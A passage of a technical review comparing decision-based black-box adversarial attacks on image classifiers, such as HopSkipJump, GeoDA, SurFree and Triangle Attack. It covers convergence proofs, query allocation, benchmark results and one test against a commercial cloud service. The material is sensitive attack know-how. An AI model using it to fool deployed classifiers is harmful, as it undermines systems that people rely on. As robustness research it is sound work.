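| 1,000 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 28.6 |
| 2,500 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
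| 5,000 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

On ResNet-50 it outperformed both attacks throughout, with a mean untargeted distance of 2.4 after 10,000 queries, compared with 4.7 for HopSkipJump. Khine and colleagues prioritized visual similarity over L2 distance, and their images scored higher on similarity in nearly every comparison.

### The floor at large budgets

A perturbation that lies entirely in the subspace can't have a cosine above ρ with the true normal. On a flat boundary at distance r, the attack therefore can't get closer than r/ρ to the original image, even with unlimited queries. The next table applies this to the running example, where the boundary is 0.16 from the original, with one batch of probes and Li and colleagues' values of ρ = 0.5 and m = 9,408.

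| Queries | L2 distance, full space | L2 distance, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The full space overtakes the subspace at B = π(ρ²d − m)/(2(1 − ρ²)), which is about 59,000 queries here. This may happen earlier on real networks. GeoDA's advantage in L2 distance had almost disappeared at 20,000 queries, and it uses only about 30% of those, or 6,000, for its last estimate.

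Maho and colleagues' mean distances at 10,000 queries suggest that a subspace can help, but that one that is too small can hurt. HopSkipJump, which uses no subspace, reached 3.48. QEBA, with 25% of the frequencies, reached 2.09, while GeoDA, with only 5,625 DCT coefficients, reached 4.63. GeoDA also discards its earlier estimates in each round, so its small subspace is probably only part of the reason for its poor result.

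An attacker can avoid the floor by adding finer patterns as the attack goes on. The rule for adding patterns suggests doing this gradually, because the share of the normal that a new pattern needs to contain shrinks as the number of probes grows.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks need many more queries, so they would benefit most from a more efficient estimate. Liu and colleagues compare the two spaces on only one targeted example, in which qFool had to make VGG-19 classify a picture of a cardoon as a vase. With 50,000 queries, the mean squared error was 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ in the full space and 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ in the subspace, so the subspace roughly halved the L2 distance.

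Larger comparisons disagree about how much a low-frequency subspace helps. Reza and colleagues' results for CGBA-H suggested a large advantage in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Khine and colleagues reran CGBA-H on ResNet-50 and got a median distance of 60.4 after 5,000 queries, nearly three times Reza and colleagues' 21.8. In the rerun, HopSkipJump did much better in the full space, with a median of 34.5. The two teams used different image pairs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The rerun probably understates what CGBA-H can do, and the lead over CGBA reported in *Latent Geometric Chords* comes partly from these weak baselines. A fairer comparison is with HopSkipJump, which had a mean distance of 21.6 after 10,000 queries, against 12.8 for the new attack.

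A subspace also can't correct a bad starting point. Maho and colleagues noticed that QEBA's adversarial images often kept the label of the starting image, even when any wrong label would have done. The attack had settled in a local minimum far from the best solution. A subspace can improve the estimate of the normal at the current boundary point, but that doesn't lead the attack to a different class.

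Targeted attacks have a further problem because the first perturbation is the difference between the starting photograph and the original, which includes fine detail outside the subspace. Steps within the subspace can't cancel that detail. It shrinks only when the attack moves the whole image closer to the original, and in a narrow target region each of those moves is small.

### Can a defender remove the advantage?

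A defender can also use the break-even condition as a target. If training makes a model less sensitive to low-frequency changes, less of its normal lies in the low-frequency subspace. With ρ below 0.335, qFool's subspace would be worse than the full space at any number of queries. The attacker could switch to the remaining frequencies, but those make up 89% of the dimensions, so the cosine would improve by at most 6%.

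Ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a model for small perturbations of any frequency, seems to have a different effect. Khine and colleagues attacked a standard vision transformer and an adversarially trained one, with 10,000 queries per image. These are the median L2 distances:

| Attack | Untargeted, standard | Untargeted, adversarially trained | Targeted, standard | Targeted, adversarially trained |
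|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (full space) | 3.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 36.1 |
| CGBA-H (DCT subspace) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

Adversarial training more than doubled HopSkipJump's untargeted distance but hardly changed CGBA-H's, and the new attack reached a smaller distance on the adversarially trained model than on the standard one. Khine and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training mainly removing a model's sensitivity to brittle high-frequency features. This would leave a larger share of the normal in the low frequencies, which raises ρ and makes the subspace more useful. CGBA-H differs from HopSkipJump in its search path as well as its subspace, so the table doesn't isolate the subspace's effect.

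The medians also don't reflect some images that are hard to attack. CGBA-H's mean untargeted distance rose from 1.8 on the standard model to 2.8 on the adversarially trained one, so the training protected part of the test set.

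## What do the convergence proofs establish, and how should queries be shared out?

An attack that stays in a subspace can't reach the closest adversarial image, however many queries it uses. For attacks in the full space, the papers on HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree each contain a convergence proof. HopSkipJump's proof and GeoDA's first theorem assume that the attacker knows the boundary normal exactly. GeoDA's second theorem adds an error term to account for a limited number of queries, and its third uses that term to divide a query budget between rounds.

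### HopSkipJump with a perfect normal

Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the L2 attack. In round t it starts from a boundary point at distance D from the original image x, moves D/t^q along the exact normal, and returns to the boundary on a straight line towards x. Let c_t be the cosine between the perturbation and the normal at the start of round t. Their Theorem 1 states that if q lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, then

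0 ≤ 1 − c_t ≤ C × t^(q−1)

in every round, for some constant C. (The range of 1/4 to 1/2 given earlier for this theorem was wrong.) The bound shrinks fastest when q is close to 1/2, where it falls almost as 1/√t.

The theorem requires a classifier with two classes and a margin S that is twice differentiable. The gradient of S may change by at most L per unit of distance within the ball around x that reaches the starting point, and its length on the boundary must stay above some positive constant. Networks with piecewise linear units don't satisfy the smoothness condition. With more than two classes, S also has a kink wherever the strongest wrong class changes. Chen and colleagues call C universal, but in their proof it depends on L, the minimum gradient length and the distance. They prove nothing comparable for the L-infinity attack.

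The proof follows the distance from x. Write η for the step as a fraction of D, so η = t^(−q). On a flat boundary, one round multiplies the squared distance by

(c/(c + η))² × (1 + 2cη + η²)

where c is the current cosine. The second factor is the growth from the step and the first is the shrinkage on the way back. For small η, the distance falls by a fraction of about η(1 − c²)/c. Curvature changes the constants and adds an error of order η², which could lengthen the perturbation.

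If q is above 1/2, the errors η² = t^(−2q) have a finite sum, so they can lengthen the perturbation by only a limited factor over the whole attack. The distance also can't fall to zero, because x isn't on the boundary. The useful reductions must therefore have a finite sum too:

Σ η_t × (1 − c_t²)/c_t < ∞

But q is below 1, so the steps η_t alone have an infinite sum. The other factor therefore can't stay above any fixed positive number, so c_t comes arbitrarily close to 1.

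### The exponent the algorithm uses

HopSkipJump sets its first step to D/√t, which corresponds to q = 1/2. The theorem excludes this value because the sum of η² is then the sum of 1/t, which is infinite, so the proof can't rule out that the errors add up without limit. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that the theorem suggests this rule. Their experiment on step lengths doesn't resolve the mismatch, because it tests only decay exponents of 0, 1/2 and 1, all outside the permitted range.

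This mismatch probably matters little in practice, because an attacker who knew the normal wouldn't need shorter steps. On a flat boundary, a step as long as the current distance halves the angle between the perturbation and the normal. In the running example, that angle starts at 89.8 degrees. After five rounds with the exact normal, it would be 2.8 degrees with full-length steps, 7.8 degrees with q = 1/2, and 11.3 degrees with q = 3/4, a value the theorem permits.

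Shorter steps help a real attack because they average out the noise in its estimates, and the theorem leaves out that noise. With the attack's real batches, a flat boundary and ideal steps, the perturbation would need about 600 rounds and a million queries to reach a cosine of 0.9.

### A rate for every round?

The second gap is in the last step of the proof, where Chen and colleagues conclude from the finite sum that its terms fall faster than 1/t, which gives the rate t^(q−1). But a finite sum doesn't guarantee that its terms fall this fast. Suppose q = 3/4, and c_t falls to 0.62 whenever t is a fourth power (1, 16, 81 and so on) and is almost exactly 1 otherwise. The terms at fourth powers are then proportional to 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on, which have a finite sum, yet c_t keeps returning to 0.62.

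Because the sum is finite, 1 − c_t must be as small as the theorem states in infinitely many rounds. Otherwise the terms would stay above some positive multiple of 1/t from some round on, and their sum would be infinite. The rate would hold in every round if the terms never increased, but the proof doesn't rule out increases.

Convergence can still be proved, but without a rate. Near c = 1, one round changes the cosine by at most a constant multiple of η_t, so the steps taken during any fall from 0.99 to 0.9 must have at least some fixed total length. Each such fall adds at least a fixed amount to the finite sum, so only finitely many can occur.

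In an earlier step, the proof also drops the squared term when it solves a quadratic equation for the fraction of the distance back to x. This is valid only if that term isn't negative, which is roughly the case when the boundary curves around the original image. Otherwise, the missing term is of order η² as long as the perturbation isn't nearly parallel to the boundary, so the proof can probably absorb it.

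These problems are in the preprint. Chen and colleagues presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2020, and anyone citing the rate should check the proof in the proceedings.

### A stationary point can be far from the nearest one

Even a complete proof would establish only that the perturbation becomes parallel to the normal, which can happen at a poor adversarial example. Suppose the original image's region is a ball of radius 10 and the image lies 0.16 from its surface. The perturbation is parallel to the normal at the closest point, and also at the opposite point, 19.84 away. Noise in the estimates would soon push an attack away from the far point, because small moves in any direction along the boundary shorten the perturbation. Noise wouldn't help much at a local minimum, where every small move along the boundary lengthens the perturbation.

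The Opt attack's convergence claim is closer to the label-only setting. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) recasts the problem as minimising a real-valued, usually continuous function, which any optimiser that needs only function values can handle. The paper bounds the number of iterations one such optimiser needs to reach a stationary point. Even so, in Chen and colleagues' untargeted L2 comparison on ImageNet, Opt's median distance after 1,000 queries was more than three times HopSkipJump's.

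### GeoDA's linear convergence

GeoDA starts each round's search from x, so its proof can follow the search direction. Let r be the distance from x to the closest boundary point, r_t the distance found in round t, and R the radius of curvature. Rahmati and colleagues assume that r is smaller than R, or equivalently that the curvature times the distance is below 1. Their Theorem 1 states that, with unlimited queries in every round, the distances converge linearly to the minimum:

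(r_{t+1} − r)/(r_t − r) → λ, with λ < 1

Each round eventually removes the same fraction of the remaining excess.

The reason is a triangle. Suppose that the original's region is a ball of radius R, and let θ_t be the angle between the search direction in round t and the direction of the closest point. The ball's centre, the image x and the boundary point found in round t are the corners of the triangle. The next search direction is parallel to the side from the centre to the boundary point, so the law of sines gives

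sin θ_{t+1} = (r_t/R) × sin θ_t

Once r_t is below R, the angle shrinks every round. For small angles the excess distance is proportional to θ², so the rate is λ = (r/R)².

The paper prints a different rate, r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), because its equation for the triangle's sides mistakenly uses R + r instead of R − r for the distance between x and the centre. The theorem's conclusion still holds, but the printed rate is at most about 0.09 for any r below R, whereas Rahmati and colleagues use λ = 0.6 in their experiments.

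Under the corrected formula, λ = 0.6 would mean that R is only 1.3 times r, so the boundary would be sharply curved, although the attack assumes it is nearly flat. With r = 0.16 and R = 100, λ would be about 0.000003, and a single round with the exact normal would remove nearly all of the excess. The value 0.6 is better read as a tuned constant than as a measurement of curvature.

The proof has a more serious problem when the adversarial region is the ball. Rahmati and colleagues cover this case in a few lines and state that the distance falls as the angle grows, when it actually rises. The same law of sines applies, but r_t can now exceed R, and when it does, the angle grows at the next step. If r = 0.9R, which meets the theorem's condition, and the first search direction is 25 degrees off, the second is 28 degrees off and the third is 36. The third misses the ball, whose edge is at 32 degrees.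 Convergence from every starting point requires R to be at least 2.4 times r. CGBA's semicircular search avoids this failure because its arc always crosses the boundary.

### The error from a limited number of queries

Theorem 2 covers an attack of T rounds with N_i queries in round i. With a chosen probability, the final excess distance is at most

λ^T (r_0 − r) + γ × Σ λ^(T−i) × r_i/√N_i

where r_0 is the distance of the first boundary point and the sum runs over the rounds i = 1 to T. The constant γ comes from the bound on the estimator's error and is about 390 at d = 150,528 with 95% probability.

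The first term is the effect of curvature, and it shrinks with more rounds. With λ = 0.6 and a starting point 40 away, it is about 24 after one round, 1.9 after six and 0.03 after fourteen. The second term is the noise. The error from each round is proportional to the distance in that round and to 1/√N_i, and every later round multiplies it by λ, so noise from the early rounds contributes little by the end.

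The numbers in this bound are not reliable. On a flat boundary, λ is zero and only the term for the last round's noise remains. For r = 0.16 and a last batch of 1,000 queries, the bound on the excess is 2.0, but a search along the estimated normal typically ends at 2.5, an excess of 2.3. The same failure occurs for any last batch below about 11,600 queries, which includes every batch GeoDA uses at the tested budgets.

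The error arises because the proof multiplies r_t by the length of the estimated normal to get the distance the attack finds. That normal has length 1 by definition, so the product is always r_t. The correct distance on a flat boundary is r divided by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals.

The theorem's general form is still reasonable, because while the cosine is small, the distance is close to r√(πd/2)/√N, which depends on N in the same way. Once a batch is much larger than πd/2, the excess over r falls as 1/N. The value of πd/2 is about 236,000 queries for an ImageNet image and 1,200 for an MNIST digit.

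### Deriving the geometric schedule

Given a total budget N, the attacker can now choose the batches that make the noise term as small as possible. The factor γλ^T is the same for every schedule, so the problem is to minimise

Σ λ^(−i) r_i/√N_i, subject to Σ N_i = N

Rahmati and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier α, which acts as a price per query. They add α(Σ N_i − N) to the sum and set the derivative with respect to each N_i to zero:

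−½ λ^(−i) r_i N_i^(−3/2) + α = 0

At the optimum, one more query therefore reduces the error by the same amount in every round. Solving for the batch size gives

N_i = (λ^(−i) r_i/(2α))^(2/3)

Finally, they treat r_i as constant, since it approaches r in the long run. This gives Theorem 3, in which each batch is λ^(−2/3) times as large as the previous one. For λ = 0.6, the factor is 1.41.

We still have to choose the number of rounds, T. If T is too large, the first batch becomes tiny, so Rahmati and colleagues fix the first batch at about 70 queries and solve for T. With a factor of 1.41, this gives 5.6 rounds for a budget of 1,000 queries, 9.99 for 5,000 and 13.98 for 20,000, which round up to the 6, 10 and 14 rounds they report. The next table gives the resulting batches, rescaled to add up to exactly the budget.

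| Query budget | Rounds | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 60 | 330 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 70 | 1,490 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 70 | 5,820 |

### The distance isn't constant

Holding r_i constant is a poor approximation for most of an attack, because the distance may fall from 40 to about 1 in the same few rounds. Far from the minimum, the distance shrinks by a factor of roughly λ per round, so λ^(−i) r_i stays the same and the exact solution gives every round an equal batch. Batches should grow only when the distance levels off.

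Suppose the closest point is 1 away, the attack starts 40 away, and λ is 0.6. With 20,000 queries and 14 rounds, the exact solution gives about 480 queries to the first round, 720 to the seventh, and 4,850 to the last. The geometric rule gives about 70 to the first and 5,820 to the last. The first seven rounds get 19% of the queries under the exact solution and 8% under the geometric rule. An attacker could approximate the exact schedule during the attack, since each round ends with a measured distance.

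The exponent 2/3 also depends on the noise falling as 1/√N. If it falls as 1/N, as it does for very large batches, the same derivation gives a growth factor of λ^(−1/2), or 1.29 at λ = 0.6.

### One round, equal rounds or growing rounds?

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ by running GeoDA with different values on ten images outside their test set. As λ approaches 0, the whole budget goes to the last round, and at λ = 1 every round gets the same number of queries. The attack did worst near these two extremes, and 0.6 worked well.

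They then compared three schedules: a single round, equal batches, and the geometric schedule with λ = 0.6. The geometric schedule gave the smallest perturbations and the single round the largest. They show the results of both tests only as curves.

The ranking would be different if the boundary were flat. With 1,000 queries in the running example, the single round would end at 2.5, the geometric schedule at 4.3, and six equal batches at 6.0, because GeoDA discards all estimates except the last. The single round's last place is therefore evidence that the normal at the first, distant boundary point differs from the normal near the image. More probes at the distant point only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong direction. Rahmati and colleagues also attribute the result to the curvature term in Theorem 2, which no number of queries in a single round can reduce.

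Ten images is a small sample for choosing a constant, but the exact value may not matter much. The growth factor is 1.27 at λ = 0.7 and 1.59 at λ = 0.5, and the attack chooses the number of rounds to fit. The test also covers only GeoDA, so it doesn't show how an attack that keeps its earlier estimates should divide its queries.

### How the other attacks divide their queries

The four attacks use a budget of 10,000 queries differently. The HopSkipJump and GeoDA rows follow from their formulas, and the SurFree row assumes eight queries per direction.

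| Attack | Rule for the next batch | Rounds | First batch | Last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100√t | 26 | 100 | 510 |
| GeoDA | 1.41 times the previous one | 12 | 70 | 2,900 |
| qFool | Grows until more probes stop paying off | 2 to 4 | Varies | Most of the budget |
| SurFree | No probes | About 1,250 directions | None | None |

Chen and colleagues briefly justify the square-root schedule by saying that the variance of the estimate should fall as the attack goes on. They don't derive an optimal batch schedule or test any others. HopSkipJump's batches can grow slowly because its perturbation keeps a share of every earlier estimate.

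Liu and colleagues use a greedy rule for qFool. It ends a round once extra probes reduce the distance too slowly, regardless of what the same queries could achieve in the next round. The printed stopping test also divides by the number of probes used so far in the round, which is zero at the start, so an implementation has to run the first group of probes before applying the test.

On a flat boundary, the distance after a qFool round depends only on that round's batch, so a fixed threshold would give similar batch sizes in every round until the budget ran out. Liu and colleagues instead observed small early batches and a large last one, probably because of curvature. Far from the image, the boundary's normal isn't the one the attacker needs, so extra probes soon stop helping and the next round begins. If so, greedy allocation would detect curvature during the attack, which GeoDA's fixed λ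 can't do. But each check for improvement requires another binary search, and nobody has compared the two allocation rules within one attack.

### SurFree on a hyperplane

SurFree does not estimate the normal, so its convergence argument need not assume a perfect estimate, but it does assume a flat boundary. Let u₁ be the direction of the first perturbation, and choose d − 1 further unit vectors that are perpendicular to u₁ and to one another. The attack finds the boundary point closest to the original image in the plane spanned by u₁ and the first of these vectors. The new perturbation points along the projection of the normal onto that plane. The attack then repeats the search in the plane spanned by this new direction and the second vector, and so on.

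After k searches, the perturbation points along the normal's projection onto the span of the k + 1 directions seen so far. After d − 1 searches those directions span the whole space, so the projection is the normal and the attack has reached the closest point. Maho and colleagues call this Property 4. Unlike the theorems for HopSkipJump and GeoDA, it gives an exact answer after a finite number of steps.

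For an ImageNet image, that is 150,527 searches, or about 1.2 million queries at eight per search. Each search adds 1/d to the squared cosine on average, so reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 300,000 queries, compared with 79,000 for a single batch of probes. An attacker who searched the directions with the largest angles first would get most of the gain early, but choosing them requires knowing the normal.

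The attack that Maho and colleagues implemented falls short of this result because it abandons some directions and searches only half of the frequencies. But its adversarial image never moves farther from the original, which HopSkipJump doesn't guarantee even when the boundary is flat.

### Curved boundaries and coordinate descent

For curved boundaries, Maho and colleagues compare SurFree with coordinate descent. They argue that if the boundary is smooth and convex, going through all the directions repeatedly leads to a local minimum, citing a general result on coordinate descent. Applying this result fully would require writing SurFree's search as the minimisation of a suitable function and checking that the function meets the result's conditions, which they don't do.

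It also matters which side of the boundary is convex. If the adversarial region is convex, it has a single closest point to the image, so a local minimum is also the global one. If the region containing the original image is convex, there may be many local minima. An image inside a rounded cube, for example, has one on each face, and the attack may finish on a face that isn't the closest.

The worst-case rate that Maho and colleagues cite for gradient descent doesn't show which kind of attack is faster, because it is a poor guide to typical boundaries. On a flat boundary, estimating the normal uses queries more efficiently, so SurFree's early lead on real networks must come from something other than its convergence rate.

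## How small a perturbation does each attack reach for a given number of queries?

None of the convergence proofs shows how small a perturbation an attack reaches in a few thousand queries, so only experiments can rank the attacks at realistic query budgets. The published results differ, sometimes by a factor of two for the same attack on the same type of network.

### HopSkipJump against its predecessors

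Chen and colleagues attacked a pre-trained ResNet-50 using 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, ten from each of ten randomly chosen classes. They compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. In targeted runs, all three attacks used the same target class and starting image. The table gives the median distances.

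| Distance and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| L2, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| L-infinity, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
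| | Opt | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| L-infinity, targeted | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| | Opt | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump reached the smallest perturbations at every query budget. After 20,000 queries, its untargeted L2 distance was 0.84, or about half a pixel level per value, and its targeted distance was 10.95, or about 7 levels. In the L2 comparisons, Opt came second at 5,000 queries and Boundary Attack came second at 20,000. The L-infinity comparisons are less fair to Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues designed only for L2 distances.

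Chen and colleagues attacked a 20-layer residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. HopSkipJump's median untargeted L2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. The targeted medians were 2.53, 0.41 and 0.21. Boundary Attack and Opt had untargeted medians of 2.78 and 2.07 after 1,000 queries, and 0.27 and 0.29 after 20,000, still more than twice HopSkipJump's. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump hadn't converged after 25,000 queries, the most that Chen and colleagues allowed.

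### Two ResNet-50 tables that can't be merged

Rahmati and colleagues also used a pre-trained ResNet-50 and ImageNet, but with 350 randomly selected images. All their attacks are untargeted. These are their medians:

| Attack | L2, 1,000 queries | L2, 5,000 | L2, 20,000 | L-infinity, 1,000 | L-infinity, 5,000 | L-infinity, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 0.297 | 0.185 | 0.052 |
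| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | – | – | – |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

In Rahmati and colleagues' tests, GeoDA reached the smallest L2 distance at all three query budgets, even when it searched the full space. But their L2 distances for HopSkipJump are 1.5, 1.7 and 2.2 times as large as those Chen and colleagues measured. Comparing GeoDA's distances with Chen and colleagues' figures instead would put HopSkipJump ahead of full-space GeoDA at every budget.

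No conversion factor can fix this. Boundary Attack did worse in the second experiment at 1,000 and 20,000 queries, but better at 5,000.

The images are one likely cause. Ten classes may be easier or harder than average, and the median of 100 images is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of the measured distances. The starting points may also differ. Chen and colleagues blend each image with uniform noise, while GeoDA finds its first boundary point similarly to qFool, which adds Gaussian noise. Rahmati and colleagues don't say which starting points they gave the other attacks. The two teams may also have used different network weights or attack settings.

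The GeoDA and HopSkipJump papers each rank their own attack first, so comparisons by people who developed neither are more useful. Reza and colleagues, who developed CGBA, found GeoDA ahead of HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries and behind at 20,000. Maho and colleagues, who developed SurFree, found GeoDA ahead at 1,000 queries and behind at 10,000 on ResNet-18. Both comparisons ran GeoDA in a low-frequency subspace, which limits how small a perturbation it can reach with many queries. GeoDA's advantage over HopSkipJump therefore looks solid at 1,000 queries but not at 20,000.

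### A median, a mean or a success rate?

The median is the distance that the attack reaches on half of the images. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack gets below a fixed distance. Defenders can multiply a network's normal accuracy by one minus the success rate to get its accuracy under attack.

Maho and colleagues attacked 350 ImageNet images on ResNet-18 and gave every attack the same first adversarial image. The table gives the share of images for which each attack found a perturbation below each L2 limit. Limits of 30, 10 and 5 correspond to average changes of about 20, 6.6 and 3.3 pixel levels.

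| Queries | L2 limit | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 500 | 10 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 500 | 5 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

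SurFree led in every row, but at 1,000 queries and the limit of 5 it led QEBA by about four images. Its lead was large only at 500 queries.

A standard ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of ImageNet test images correctly. (Maho and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.3024, which matches its usual error rate.) With 2,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 5, SurFree would therefore reduce the accuracy to about 35%.

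The choice of perturbation limit can reverse a ranking. At 1,000 queries, GeoDA beat QEBA at the limits of 30 and 10 but lost clearly at 5. GeoDA's median perturbation was also slightly smaller, just under 10 compared with just over 10 for QEBA, but a comparison of medians does not show that QEBA produced more of the very small perturbations.

A few difficult images can dominate a mean. SurFree's mean distance after 1,000 queries was 10.2, but its median must have been below 10, since 57% of the images were that close. By 10,000 queries, SurFree had fallen from first place to second, with a mean of 2.72 compared with QEBA's 2.09. HopSkipJump's mean of 3.48 at that budget comes from the version that starts with a batch of 10 probes instead of the usual 100.

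These results also conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found perturbations below 9.75 on half of the images after 1,000 queries. In Maho and colleagues' experiment, HopSkipJump's perturbations were below 10 on only 23% of images after 1,000 queries and on 40% after 2,000.

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues built a framework for identifying which results from different papers can fairly be compared. It ties each success rate to a threat model, meaning what the attacker can access and which limits apply. This rules out invalid comparisons, such as one between results under an L2 limit and an L-infinity limit, but it doesn't remove differences in images or starting points.

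### Triangle Attack at 1,000 queries

Triangle Attack's developers used success rates too, with 200 ImageNet images, five networks and the same kind of starting point as SurFree. These are the results on ResNet-18 for four of the eight attacks after 1,000 queries, at the same three limits as in their comparison of versions (0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 in root-mean-square change):

| Attack | L2 below 39 | L2 below 19 | L2 below 3.9 |
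|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 83.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| GeoDA | 99.5% | 90.0% | 30.5% |
| SurFree | 98.5% | 87.0% | 36.0% |
| Triangle Attack | 100% | 94.0% | 51.5% |

Triangle Attack had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and limit, and GeoDA beat it by half a percentage point in the other. The strictest limit separates the attacks best, since three of the four succeed on close to 100% of images at the loosest one. On Inception-v3, the hardest network to attack, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 32.5% of images at the loosest limit, and Triangle Attack on 96.5%.

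Even two experiments on ResNet-18 with the same query budget give inconsistent results. GeoDA found perturbations below 5 on 21% of the images in Maho and colleagues' experiment, but below the stricter limit of 3.9 on 30.5% of the images in the Triangle Attack experiment. HopSkipJump and SurFree also succeeded more often under the stricter limit. Either the 200 images in the Triangle Attack experiment were easier or the two teams ran the attacks differently.

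The Triangle Attack paper also tests the attacks on Tencent Cloud, a commercial image-recognition service, using 20 images. Within 200 queries and at a perturbation limit of 0.05, Triangle Attack succeeded on 15 images, GeoDA on 13, SurFree on 12, QEBA on 11 and HopSkipJump on 6. Within 1,000 queries and at a limit of 0.01, the figures were 13, 12, 10, 9 and 6, in the same order. Twenty images are too few to rank Triangle Attack against GeoDA, but HopSkipJump was clearly behind at these budgets.

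### How far away is the closest adversarial image?

White-box attacks are a reference for all these distances because they can follow the exact gradient. Rahmati and colleagues list two in their L2 column, DeepFool at 0.026 and the Carlini–Wagner attack at 0.034. If these figures are taken literally, GeoDA's best result of 1.01 is 39 times DeepFool's.

Those two entries are almost certainly squared distances. Liu and colleagues report mean squared errors of 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner on ResNet-50. Multiplying these by d = 150,528 gives squared L2 distances of 0.026 and 0.034, the same numbers as in the GeoDA table. The L2 distances are the square roots, 0.16 and 0.18.

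The two papers share two authors, and their tables also give the same numbers of iterations and gradient computations for these attacks. So Rahmati and colleagues probably copied the white-box rows from the qFool experiment, which used 50 images, instead of running the attacks on their own 350.

The label-only rows in the same table don't seem to have this problem. For qFool after 10,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' mean squared error of 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ gives a squared distance of 15.5 and an L2 distance of 3.9. Rahmati and colleagues list qFool at 7.52 after 5,000 queries and 1.12 after 20,000, and only the L2 distance of 3.9 falls between these values.

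GeoDA's best distance is therefore about 6 times the white-box distance. The white-box distance is uncertain, as Brendel and colleagues' results for the same two white-box attacks convert to 0.11 and 0.18. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the closest adversarial image, so the true minimum distance may also be smaller.

Chen and colleagues say that untargeted HopSkipJump needs 10,000 to 15,000 queries on ImageNet to match the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's L2 distance of 0.96. This comparison favors HopSkipJump because 0.96 is the distance for a *targeted* white-box attack, which has a harder goal. The untargeted white-box distance is 0.16, and HopSkipJump's distance after 20,000 queries is 0.84, about five times as large. Boundary Attack, which also uses only labels, reached 0.12, but with around a million queries per image.

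On CIFAR-10 the gap closes with far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues report an average distance of 0.33 for the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, and targeted HopSkipJump matches it with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. However, they compare HopSkipJump's median with Carlini–Wagner's average, which favours HopSkipJump if a few images have large distances.

### Does the flat-boundary formula predict these distances?

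The white-box distance makes it possible to test the flat-boundary assumption on real results. If the boundary is a hyperplane at distance r from the image, a search along a normal estimated from N probes ends at a distance of

r√(1 + πd/(2N))

Full-space GeoDA is the best test case because only its last batch of probes affects the result. That batch has about 330 probes for 1,000 queries, 1,490 for 5,000 and 5,820 for 20,000. The multiplier of r is the same for every image, so the predicted median is that multiplier times the median white-box distance.

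The formula also predicts the L-infinity distance. Taking signs lowers the cosine by about 20%, so this distance is the predicted L2 distance divided by 0.8√d (about 310). The table uses r = 0.16.

| Query budget | L2, predicted | L2, reported | L-infinity, predicted | L-infinity, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 11.76 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

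If the first batch keeps all 70 queries, the first prediction is 4.0 instead of 4.3, but the probes then total about 1,160.

The L2 prediction is much too small at 1,000 queries and almost exactly right at 20,000. The test is too rough to show whether this is because the boundary is flat near the image and curved further away. The white-box distance comes from different images, and the formula ignores the queries used for boundary searches and the limits on pixel values. With the range of 0.11 to 0.18 from the published white-box results, the predictions are 2.9 to 4.8 at 1,000 queries, 1.4 to 2.3 at 5,000, and 0.7 to 1.2 at 20,000. The predictions still miss at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but the close match at 20,000 could be luck.

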